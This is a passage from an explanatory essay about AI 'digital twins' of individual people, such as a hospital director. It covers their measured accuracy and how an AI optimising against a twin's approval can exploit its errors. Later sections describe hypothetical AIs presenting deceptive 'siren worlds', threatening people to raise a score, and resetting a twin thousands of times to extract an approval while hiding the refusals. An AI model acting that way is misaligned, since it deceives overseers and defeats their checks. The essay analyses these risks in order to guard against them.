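Suppose hospital directors rate the importance of local access to care at 50 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it at 74, a deviation of +24. Part of that may be noise from her mood or a careless click, which would disappear if someone asked her again. Say her stable deviation is +20. If Ana also tends to rate everything about 5 points high, the remaining +15 reflects her particular concern about local access. Ahn and colleagues call this remainder the person-by-item signal, and it is what most distinguishes Ana's judgment from another director's.

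Nobody can separate these parts using one answer from one person. Ahn and colleagues estimated their typical sizes from the survey by Toubia and colleagues, in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They found that 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations was stable and the rest was noise. Person-by-item signal made up 54.8 of those 61.2 percentage points. This means people's answers differ from the average mostly because they hold particular views on particular questions, and those views last at least a few weeks.

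The twins recovered about 10% of this signal, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. Inconsistency in people's answers therefore can't explain the twins' poor performance.

Ahn and colleagues also tried ignoring the individual and predicting that each person would give the average of everyone else's answers. This was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Toubia and colleagues' tasks, it reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. A normalised accuracy of around 90% is therefore no evidence that a twin has captured anything specific to the person it copies. The comparison slightly favours the average, because calculating it requires other people's answers to the same question, which nobody has for an entirely new question.

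The twins did contain some personal information. When the researchers swapped twins' predictions between participants, the small relationship between the predictions and people's deviations almost vanished. More information about a person helped slightly. In the Columbia studies, the share of the variation in deviations that the model could predict rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than GPT-4.1, predicting between 2.2% and 3.4%.

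One reason may be that information about a person helps only with related questions. On ten questions about public policy, the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions on other topics, they recovered less than 1%, even though people's views on those were nearly as stable. A long record of Ana's politics could help her twin predict her view of health spending but be of little help in predicting whether she would close this ward.

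The models also seem to miss information that is in the record. When Ahn and colleagues gave the same records to a simple statistical method, it predicted two to three times as much of the variation in deviations as the twins did. The method had an easier task because it could also learn from other people's answers to the target question, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much the twins missed.

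Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins seem more lifelike, but it didn't make them better copies. In the Columbia data, the spread of their answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the person-by-item signal they recovered fell by more than half. In Toubia and colleagues' data, that signal fell by about nine-tenths. The fine-tuned twins disagreed with one another about as much as people do, but their unusual opinions didn't match those of the people they copied.

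### Why a German panel gave better results

Kinzinger and Hartmann's results are more encouraging. They built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure. At that correlation, the twins would identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 70% of the time, by the same rough calculation as before.

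Personal information also made a bigger difference. With one of the models, accuracy rose nearly 11 points, from about 65% with an empty description to 76% with the full record, compared with a gain of 1.4 points in the Columbia study. The improvement was largest on questions where the person's answer was not the most common one, which is where a twin can do better than a guess of the most common answer.

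The researchers suggest that each question in the German survey reveals more about the individual than the personality and reasoning tests in the Columbia records. The choice of test questions probably matters too, since about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, and only 3.8% concerned attitudes, values and personality. Kinzinger and Hartmann picked the test questions at random from the same survey they used to build the twins, so a twin often had closely related facts to work from. If a record shows that someone rents a city flat and works part-time, a model can infer a lot about that person's household, but it will have more trouble inferring what the person would sacrifice to keep a rural ward open. The German study also has no retest, and its ceiling may be well above 0.590 because facts about housing and employment are so stable.

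The study found that the amount of information given to a twin mattered more than which questions the researchers chose, although most of the benefit came from the first three-quarters of the information. Raw questions and answers worked better than a written summary, which loses detail. For example, one woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed, and the summary reduced this to a plain statement that she didn't get annoyed. Letting the models reason before answering improved the correlation for two of the three models but did little for accuracy.

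### Training for helpfulness and its effect on simulation

Most twins run on models trained to be good assistants, and that training seems to make the models worse at imitating people. Developers start with a base model, which only continues text, and then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give correct answers.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. It measured how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models did better in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average, but in the Qwen family the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. The base models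 themselves kept improving.

The gap on reasoning tasks was among the largest. People take shortcuts and make predictable errors, and post-training rewards models for avoiding them. This could help explain why the twins in the Columbia study were hyper-rational. An assistant that gives better advice than Ana would may predict her behavior less accurately.

Binz and colleagues also found that telling a model about a participant made almost no difference to its predictions of that person's responses. But they had much less information to give it than the twin builders did, mainly demographics, any clinical diagnosis and summary scores from questionnaires. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on sparse descriptions than against relying on a two-hour interview.

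Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier collection of experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But Centaur learned how people behave in general. It performed poorly when Peng and colleagues used it as the basis for twins, though they thought their setup might be part of the reason.

### Moral judgments and real decisions

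Whether to close a ward is a moral question as well as a practical one, and surveys contain few questions like it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 comparison in which GPT-3.5 rated 464 moral scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. This shows that the model could distinguish between scenarios that almost everyone rates differently, such as yelling at a waiter and a serious assault. It doesn't measure whether the model can predict how one person's moral judgments differ from another's.

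Models can match people's average moral judgments and still differ from them about motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, described a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models ranked the doctor's moral character across these choices in the same order as people did, but they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. If Ana suspects that a colleague is reporting fraud to settle a score, her twin may not share her suspicion, even if it agrees with her that reporting was right.

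Models can also agree with people about blame but decide differently. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) presented 12 models with two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had drunk heavily, smoked, used drugs or eaten badly. People rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.42 out of 5, and the models' average was 4.43. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually chose to allocate it at random, and judged it unfair to decide based on past behaviour. Longer reasoning brought the models' responsibility ratings closer to people's but, if anything, made them more likely to choose random allocation.

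If Ana would give priority to the patient who had looked after her own health, a twin that recommends a lottery is substituting the model's ethics for Ana's, even though a lottery may well be the better policy. The hospital's board could easily overlook this, since the twin's account of who was to blame would sound just like Ana.

The models in that experiment simulated anonymous participants rather than particular people, as they did in the main comparison in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. There, about 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% of the models' choices. The models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to toss a coin. A twin that rarely shows indecision is a poor guide to which decisions its owner would want to think about for longer.

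Tests that follow named individuals outside ordinary surveys are rarer, and their results are no better. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work, then asked both the workers and their twins to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The twins' ratings had a realistic overall distribution but didn't match those of the particular people they copied. *How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,001 character profiles to test whether models could predict a character's successive actions as a situation developed, and even the best models at the time struggled.

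The economic games were the closest these experiments came to real decisions, and they involved small sums. None of the experiments followed managers, doctors or judges as they made decisions that affected other people and checked whether their simulations would have decided the same way. Tools that predict patients' wishes have come closer to this, but they are not much more accurate than patients' relatives.

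Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the newest used in the individual-level tests. The stronger models could simulate people more accurately, because the records contain information that earlier models failed to use. But the results from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are a reason not to assume that a model that is better at mathematics or programming will be better at simulating Ana.

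### How accurate Ana's twin would have to be

No single level of accuracy makes a twin good enough, because the cost of a mistake depends on what the twin is for.

A twin that only advises can be wrong fairly often, as long as people know how often. If the board wants to know what Ana thinks while she is away, her twin should at least predict her views better than the average director's answer does. Today's twins generally don't, though Ana's might on subjects her record covers well, such as health policy, if someone has checked its predictions against her answers to similar questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as exact copies. Ana could ask her twin for an opinion, but the board shouldn't quote that opinion as hers.

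Acting for Ana requires a higher standard, which depends on how much harm a wrong decision does. Suppose a delegate saves her 10 minutes on each request, and a decision she would reject takes two hours to fix. Delegating saves time overall only if she would reject fewer than one decision in twelve, so she must find at least 92% acceptable. That may be achievable for shift swaps, where most requests are routine and she would often accept either answer. But 92% is well above the 69% of survey answers that the Stanford twins matched, and above the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. On questions where Ana is that inconsistent, the delegate should ask her instead of guessing.

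Ana would also need evidence that the delegate meets the standard. About 35 acceptable decisions in a row would give her 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in twelve, provided the test cases resemble the ones it will face. If a mistake would take 500 hours to repair, the error rate has to be below one in 3,000, and she would need about 9,000 acceptable decisions in a row. She will never make 9,000 decisions about closing wards, so no test could show that her delegate is accurate enough to decide on a closure alone.

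Even a perfect score on today's measures wouldn't be enough for a twin that defines a powerful AI's goal, because that goal depends on thinking Ana hasn't done. Small errors could also add up over a long process of reflection. If each step has a 99% chance of being faithful to her, and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance that all 100 steps are faithful is about 37%.

The evidence suggests that twins move away from their humans towards opinions they share with other twins, including a trust in technology that many of those humans lack. So although a hyper-rational twin ignores Ana's irrational fears, it may not be closer to what she would think if she knew more and reasoned better, which is what the goal is supposed to reflect. Ana might reach the twin's opinions if she thought for long enough, but a twin that starts with them can't show that she would.

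An average score also doesn't show how bad the worst errors are. A twin could match Ana on 99 questions out of 100 and approve something on the other one that would horrify her. A board that asks the twin a few ordinary questions may never see that answer, but an AI searching for whatever the twin rates most highly might find it.

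## What happens when an AI searches for whatever the simulated person approves

Suppose an AI at Ana's hospital generates thousands of plans for the ward and carries out the one her twin rates highest. A plan can get the highest rating because it is good or because the twin overrates it, so the search selects for the twin's mistakes as well as for good plans.

### Choosing the best of many plans

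Let *V* be how good a plan is by the real Ana's careful judgment, and *S* the score her twin gives it, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that *V* and *S* are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and they are related by a straight line plus bell-shaped noise. If their correlation is *r*, plans with a score of *s* have an average *V* of *r* × *s*.

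The AI generates *N* plans and picks the one with the highest score. Write *M(N)* for the expected highest of *N* random draws from the bell curve, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Averaging over the possible winning scores gives:

expected true value of the chosen plan = *r* × *M(N)*

| | Best of 10 plans | Best of 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Twin's score for the chosen plan | 1.54 | 3.24 |
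| True value if *r* = 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.59 |
| True value if *r* = 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.62 |

On average, the chosen plan is worse than it looks, and the gap grows as the search widens, from 0.77 to 1.62 at *r* = 0.5. But searching more widely helps. The chance that the chosen plan is worse than an average one falls from about 20% to about 3%, and a twin with *r* = 0.5 that rates about 90 plans does as well as a twin with *r* = 0.8 that rates 10. Under these assumptions, an imperfect twin reduces the benefit of searching but never makes more searching harmful.

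The published twin studies don't provide a value for *r*. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* reports an average correlation of 0.20 across people, whereas *r* is a correlation across plans for one person. A twin built with no information about Ana could still rank a transfer to a good new unit above sending patients home untreated, as nearly any director would. Its *r* could therefore be high even if the correlation across people were zero. Estimating *r* would require Ana and her twin to rate the same plans, and the estimate would hold only for plans like those.

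### When a few errors are enormous

The formula relies on the bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when such errors are more common. They treat a score as true value plus error, and call the error heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

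Each option's score is its true value plus an error. If the errors have very light tails and are independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the options scoring above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, that average falls back to the average for a random option. Huge errors are then much more common than huge true values, so an extremely high score nearly always comes from a huge error and is almost no evidence that the option is good.

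Suppose Ana's twin has an *r* of 0.8 for nearly all plans but completely misreads one in 10,000, perhaps because the plan closes the ward but calls the closure something else. It gives every misread plan a score of 20. On average, these plans are as good as the rest.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a misread plan | Expected true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.35 |
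| 10,000 | 63% | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Searching more plans improves the hospital's choice up to about 1,000 plans. Beyond that, it makes the choice worse, until it is no better than picking a plan at random. Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault, because the misread plans lower the overall correlation only from 0.80 to 0.78, and a test with 300 plans has a 3% chance of including a misread plan.

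This is extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which a measure tracks value among ordinary options but not among the extreme ones that a hard search finds.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an AI that picks the best of *N* answers when true value has an upper limit. If the errors follow a bell curve, increasing *N* keeps improving the result. With somewhat heavier tails the improvement levels off, and with very heavy tails the result returns to that of a random choice. In an example where half the answers are correct, the best *N* was 5 for the heaviest-tailed errors tested, 11 for lighter ones and 22 to 24 for the lightest. The paper also proves that no test on a limited number of options can rule out a later decline, since a rare kind of error may not have appeared yet.

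Even if a judge's errors are bell-shaped rather than heavy-tailed, the search can do worse than picking at random when the judge is most erratic about the worst options, because the largest overestimates then go to bad plans. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that optimisation stays useful when true value has a heavier tail than the errors. If one plan for the ward would be far better than all the others, its merit could outweigh the twin's errors.

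### Evidence from models trained to judge

The closest thing to a simulated judge in wide use is a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score an AI's answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, even when they searched for text that would score unusually well. That is reassuring, but their favourable result also requires the judge's errors to be independent of an option's true value, and they think real errors probably are not. In one of their examples, the judge's errors are bell-shaped and average zero at every level of value, but the judge makes errors only about middling options. The highest scores then all go to middling options, and extreme optimisation gains nothing.

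This kind of dependence may explain why optimising hard against small reward models eventually lowered the quality of the answers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, such as mathematics and programming. The highest-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. One model was most accurate when choosing between two programs, and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32. Three others did worse than random selection even when choosing between just two programs.

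Simulated people can fail in the same way. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent learned to carry out tasks for a simulated user, a language model that gave instructions and answered questions. When this simulator's replies varied little, the agent kept scoring well with it. But the agent's score with a different language model playing the user rose during training and then fell, because the agent had learned the first simulator's quirks. A more varied simulator reduced the problem. Both simulators played generic users, not particular people, and the second was still a model rather than a real person.

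The quirks may make simulated people too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4o, playing a customer, was polite in 49% of its turns, while real customers were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers also volunteered more details and complained less. A twin of Ana with the same habits would approve plans that the real Ana would argue with.

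### Worlds that look good to a judge

A more accurate copy would remove the errors that the real person wouldn't make. But Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that a wide enough search could defeat even a perfect copy, because the search would find the weaknesses in the person's own judgment.

In Armstrong's thought experiment, a secretly malicious AI must design future worlds and present them honestly. People inspect the designs, and any world they approve becomes real. The AI can choose only which worlds to present, so it looks for a "siren world", which seems irresistible on inspection but conceals terrible suffering. The suffering can stay hidden because a whole future contains far more than anyone can examine.

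The malicious AI only illustrates the problem. Siren worlds are among the possible worlds whether or not anyone designs them, so an unrestricted search for the world a judge likes best could find one even without malice. Armstrong got the idea from Christiano's 2012 scheme.

The search picks the top-ranked world, not a typical one, so it can miss really good worlds even though they may be much more common than siren worlds, which need both the suffering and some way of hiding it. Armstrong expects the winner to be a "marketing world", where everything serves to impress the inspector. He compares a world of happy people who live as they please with a world of puppets that an AI makes look happy. The puppets can score higher on any measure an outside observer can check. If the inspector adds an automatic check, the search finds a world that passes both that check and the inspection.

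For the ward, the winning plan might improve every figure Ana would think to check, while patients die on the hour's drive to the next hospital and appear in neither hospital's records.

Defenders of simulated reflection reply that the simulated people could foresee these problems, for instance by isolating part of their own process and studying it from outside. Armstrong doubts that they would necessarily notice every problem, or notice it before they had changed themselves. The argument is strongest when the AI chooses what to show the judge. It is weaker when the simulated Ana writes her own plan, although she could still fall for a bad argument she found herself. Armstrong shows that such worlds are possible, but nobody has measured how wide a search would have to be to find one.

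### Influence on the simulated answer

In a comment on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader worried that the AI in Christiano's scheme might get the simulated people to return a number that is easy to make high. If they predict how the AI will behave, it can influence them through its choice of behaviour, without sending them a message. For example, if the simulated Ana would give in to an AI that threatened to hurt people unless she returned a high number, the AI would have a reason to make that threat.

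Another reader answered that the simulated people should take no input from the AI, and run no copy of it until they know how to do so safely. But they can reward good behaviour only by looking at how the AI behaves, and that gives the AI a way to influence them. QACI's use of a past day makes such influence harder, but if Ana knows how QACI works, she could still imagine the future AI and respond to what she imagines.

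The same incentive can appear in any AI that learns its goal from someone. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) points out that the values such an AI already has may lead it to manipulate how it learns new ones. He offers a full solution for AIs that assign a probability to each goal they might have, but adds that this design may be too restrictive.

### A judge that anyone can reset

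If an adviser misleads the real Ana, she may find out and trust him less next time, or her colleagues may warn her about him. A twin has no such defence unless its builders add one. After every refusal, the AI can restart the twin from the same saved state and try new wording, and the twin has no record of the earlier attempts.

Suppose each rewording of a bad plan has a one in 1,000 chance of winning the twin's approval. An adviser who tries three rewordings has a 0.3% chance of getting one approved. An AI that tries 5,000 has a 99.3% chance, and it can improve its odds further by reading the reasons for each refusal. If the board sees only the approved version, it will believe that Ana's twin supports the plan, although the twin rejected it thousands of times.

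*Artificial Influence* (2023) likens an AI that drafts many replies and sends the most persuasive one to a politician who has a team of speechwriters. An AI with a simulated twin of Ana can also test its drafts on the twin, then send the real Ana the one that persuaded the twin most.

An approval that comes after 4,999 refusals should count as a refusal. Builders could limit the number of attempts, let the twin remember earlier ones, and show the board every refusal alongside the approval.

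### How far AI can move real people

Recent experiments suggest that the real Ana would be vulnerable too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically took 14 minutes.

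The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised over three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

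The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

Some participants may have changed their minds because they learned something true. But inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were hardly more likely to think that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false. This kind of persuasion changes what people approve of without reliably leading them to approve better plans.

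Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Ana might also be harder to persuade about a ward she has run for years than members of the public are about national policy. However, the AI in these experiments had only one conversation with each stranger and no copy of the person to practise on. A hospital can also close a ward long before the effect of a conversation fades.

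### Searching less

One remedy is to stop the AI from always choosing the top-rated plan. A quantilizer takes the plans that ordinary planning would produce, ranks them by approval, and chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the best tenth. With the best tenth, any plan is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as under ordinary planning. In the example with one misread plan in 10,000, the chance of choosing a misread plan is therefore 0.1%, compared with 9.5% for the best of 1,000. The expected true value falls from 2.35 to 1.40, so the hospital loses about 40% of the benefit but reduces the risk to roughly a hundredth.

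The size of the fraction matters a great deal. If the AI chose from the top one in 10,000, every candidate would be a misread plan. The starting plans also have to be ordinary, because choosing among them at random offers much less protection if other AIs have already written them to win Ana's approval.

Developers often use a different limit, which penalises a model in training for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can behave normally almost all the time, occasionally produce an output with an enormous score, and incur almost no penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that taking the best of a limited number of samples avoids the severe form of this problem if the tails are only moderately heavy.

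*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the general idea with a proof that an AI with an imperfect goal can still improve on the present if its abilities are limited enough, whereas a sufficiently capable AI with the same goal causes a catastrophe. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that making an AI optimise less strongly would weaken its planning too much to be worthwhile. It considers it more promising to train an AI on an overseer's approval of each step rather than on later results, which gives the AI less reason to set up a trick several steps ahead.

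A limit is easier to choose when someone can check the answers. In the setting where Gui and colleagues found that the highest-scoring programs were worse than average, a limit chosen on one set of problems raised accuracy on another set by about 9 percentage points. They could choose it this way because running a program shows whether it works. Nobody has a comparable way to check plans to close wards.

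### Agreement between models and a return to Ana

The hospital could also build several models of Ana and act only when they all approve. If three models each misread one plan in 10,000 and their errors are independent, all three will misread the same plan only once in a trillion. But if a tenth of the misreadings come from something the models share, such as the language model underneath, all three will misread about one plan in 100,000. A search through a million plans would then find about ten that all three misread.

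Models built by different companies from different records would probably share fewer errors, and *LOGIGEN* recommends a similar mix of underlying models for simulated users. But an AI that knows the rule can still search for plans that all the models wrongly approve. Adding more accurate copies of Ana also wouldn't correct a weakness in her own judgment. Disagreement among the models may be more useful than agreement because it identifies plans that a human should review.

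The remaining safeguard is to show the plan to the real Ana. She would catch many of the errors that only her copies make, such as the closure under another name. But she has to see the plan the AI intends to carry out. Christiano's HCH design sends a random 1% of questions to the real person, which works well for measuring average accuracy. If she checks a random 1% of a search's results, however, there is only a 1% chance that they include the one the AI chooses.

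How the plan is presented to her also matters. If the AI writes the summary after practicing on her twin, the board may learn little more from her approval than it did from the twin's. Someone who gains nothing from her approval should describe the plan to her, along with a few lower-ranked alternatives and the twin's reasons for refusing earlier versions. She should also have time to consult the nurses and patients the plan affects before the AI can act.

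## How stress, emotion and the simulated setting change a person's judgment

Showing a plan to the real Ana protects patients only if she is in a fit condition to judge it. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 10 she rates closing the ward at 7 when she is calm and at 4 when she is under pressure. Her twin's builders work from her emails, and she wrote 70% of them on pressured days. A twin that averages what it finds will report:

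0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.9

Ana does not hold this view either when she is calm or when she is under pressure. If the board closes wards that score 5 or more, the twin's score keeps this ward open, though Ana would close it when calm. The outcome depends on what share of her emails Ana happened to write on pressured days. If that share had been 60%, the twin would have reported 5.2 and the board would have closed the ward.

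### View, state and noise

Any single answer from Ana has three parts:

answer = usual view + effect of her state + noise

Ana's usual view is the average of her answers across the states she is normally in. If she is under pressure half the time, that average is 5.5, and her state moves each answer 1.5 points above or below it. Someone could instead treat her calm answer as her real view and her pressured answer as a 3-point error. More data can't settle which is right, because the disagreement is about whether her average or her calm answer should count as her view.

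Noise is the variation in a person's answers when she is asked the same question repeatedly in the same state. To separate it from the effect of pressure, researchers have to ask her several times in each state. If she answers 6, 7 and 8 on calm days and 3, 4 and 5 on pressured ones, pressure probably affects her answers. With only one answer from each state, a careless click could explain the difference.

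Twin studies rarely collect data on mood. Ahn and colleagues separated stable views from noise by comparing two answers given about a month apart, but this comparison can't show how much of the noise came from mood. If a low mood lasted through both surveys, its effect on the answers would also have looked like a stable opinion.

The usual accuracy score makes this worse. If the test questions come from the same mixture of days as the emails, a twin that always answers 4 is wrong by 0.9 points on average and scores 0.90. The averaging twin scores 0.86, and one that always gives the calm answer scores 0.77. Builders therefore get a higher score by copying Ana at her most harried. Instead of averaging, a language model may pick up the tone of a question and answer as the calm Ana on one day and the pressured Ana on the next, and the board wouldn't know which one it had consulted.

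### Predicting oneself in another state

Ana could try to correct for this by telling the builders how pressure affects her, but the economist George Loewenstein's work suggests that she would do it badly. When people are calm, they tend to underestimate how hunger, pain, fear or desire will change what they want, which Loewenstein calls the "hot-cold empathy gap".

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment*, review several examples of people's current state affecting their predictions. Asked to imagine being lost without food or water, people who had just exercised expected thirst to bother them more than people who were about to exercise did. In another study, heroin users said how much they would value an extra maintenance dose a week later. Those who had just received their normal dose valued the extra one about half as highly as those who were still waiting for theirs.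 Both groups were judging the same future event, by which time their present craving would be irrelevant.

In their own experiment, 35 male students answered questions about sex on a scale from 0 to 100. Twenty-four of them answered both when calm and when sexually aroused, at least a day apart. The questions covered what attracted them, what they would do to obtain sex (including morally questionable things), and whether they would risk their health. Arousal changed the answers in all three areas. For example, the average answer to whether they could enjoy sex with someone they hated rose from 53 to 77.

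Twelve of the men answered a third time after they had calmed down, and their answers were indistinguishable from their first calm ones, so they apparently learned nothing lasting from having been in the other state. With 12 people, the test could have missed a modest change. All the answers were also hypothetical, so the study doesn't show what anyone would actually have done. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the experiment with 91 men and women, found the same effect, but smaller.

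The same gap affects moral and legal judgments. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) ran four experiments in which people judged interrogation methods such as cold, sleep deprivation and solitary confinement, some while experiencing a mild version of the same distress. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Crossing the Line* (2011), these people held an arm in ice water, stood outside in the Chicago cold, sat through the end of a night class after a full day's work, or played a game in which others excluded them. Compared with people who were comfortable, they rated the methods as more painful and were more likely to call them torture.

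In the fourth experiment, the difference came from the comfortable people, who underestimated the pain. An AI that treated their calm judgment as the standard would have made the same mistake. People who had felt the pain a few minutes earlier judged no differently from people who had never felt it.

### Stress and risky choices

These experiments used strong feelings closely tied to the question. Ana's pressure is more general, and the evidence on general stress is much weaker.

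*Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand that pooled 32 laboratory experiments with 1,829 people. Stress made people take more risks in tasks where risk-taking lost them rewards, by 0.26 standard deviations; in other tasks the effect was 0.01 standard deviations. With the larger effect, a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. If hospital directors' ratings of a closure have a standard deviation of 2 points, even the larger effect would change Ana's rating by only about half a point.

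Other studies found no significant effect of stress on people's choices. In *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016) found that stress did not change how 120 people chose between gambles. The participants were tested on two days, each time after either a stressful cold-water test or a harmless version of it. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled 11 studies and found no significant effect on whether people preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Their estimate was imprecise (−0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20), so they couldn't rule out a moderate effect.

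Fear seems to have the opposite effect from stress. Across 68 samples with 9,544 people, more fearful or anxious people took fewer risks and saw more danger, with an average correlation of 0.22. A builder who labels all of Ana's bad days "stressed" may therefore combine days when she was rash with days when she was timid.

People also differ in how they respond to the same event. Dreyer and colleagues had students give a speech about their own death, subtract 17 repeatedly from 2,043 in front of judges, and hold an arm in near-freezing water. Students whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose sharply gambled more cautiously than unstressed students did. Those with only a small rise were more willing than unstressed students to arrange to meet a stranger from an online chatroom. The study split 80 participants into small groups, so the exact pattern may not replicate, but it illustrates how stress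 can have large effects on individuals even when the average effect is near zero.

A "hot" state, such as hunger, doesn't always harm decisions. In three studies in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, people who were moderately hungry or had more appetite made more advantageous choices than people with less hunger or appetite. The paper's explanation is that hot states make people rely on their feelings, which can help when a problem is complex and its outcome uncertain.

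Laboratory stress is also brief and harmless, because ethics committees would not approve an experiment as stressful as a year of budget cuts. The small averages are a reason to doubt that a hard morning would take Ana from 7 to 4, but they are weak evidence about what a year of cuts would do.

### Stress and moral choices

Most research on stress and moral judgment uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one. Accepting the killing is called the utilitarian answer. In early experiments, stress made people less willing to give this answer. *Anticipatory Stress Increases Deontological Inclinations* describes an experiment by Youssef and colleagues in which the effect appeared in "personal" dilemmas, where the killing involves direct physical harm.

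Later work makes this look less reliable. Zou, Wu and Liu (2025), in *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found*, reanalyzed an earlier study's data on long-term stress and ran a new study with a plan published in advance. Neither detected an effect. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports an effect in the opposite direction during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people who felt more worn out by news about the virus gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas about it.

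*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 results from 14,003 people whom experimenters had distracted, mentally exhausted, hurried or encouraged to rely on intuition or reflection. The overall effect on sacrificial dilemmas was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and the same was true for personal dilemmas alone.

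Closing a ward resembles the "impersonal" dilemmas, in which the harm is indirect. These usually provoke weaker emotions, so stress may affect Ana's decision less than it would a choice to push someone off a bridge. But she knows the nurses and patients, and no participant in these experiments knew the people on the tracks.

Illness lasts much longer than any of these laboratory states. In the review that found that about 30% of patients' treatment preferences changed unpredictably, some changes may have been noise, some may have come from passing pain or low mood, and some from patients learning what life with the illness was like. A doctor might ask again next week if the patient is in unusual pain, but should accept the new answer if the patient has learned something. A predictor built from the patient's earlier writings can't distinguish these cases.

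### The judges and their lunch

The best-known evidence that a bodily state changes serious decisions comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that the share of rulings in a prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that mental fatigue might be the cause. If they were right, a twin trained on rulings from the end of a session would refuse nearly everyone.

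But the order of the cases was not random. Critics who interviewed lawyers, a panel judge and prison and court staff learned that a board tries to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually go last. In the critics' data, prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. The success rate would therefore fall during a session that began with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones, even if the judges never tired. But it would fall only to about 15%, so the order of cases can't explain a fall to almost zero.

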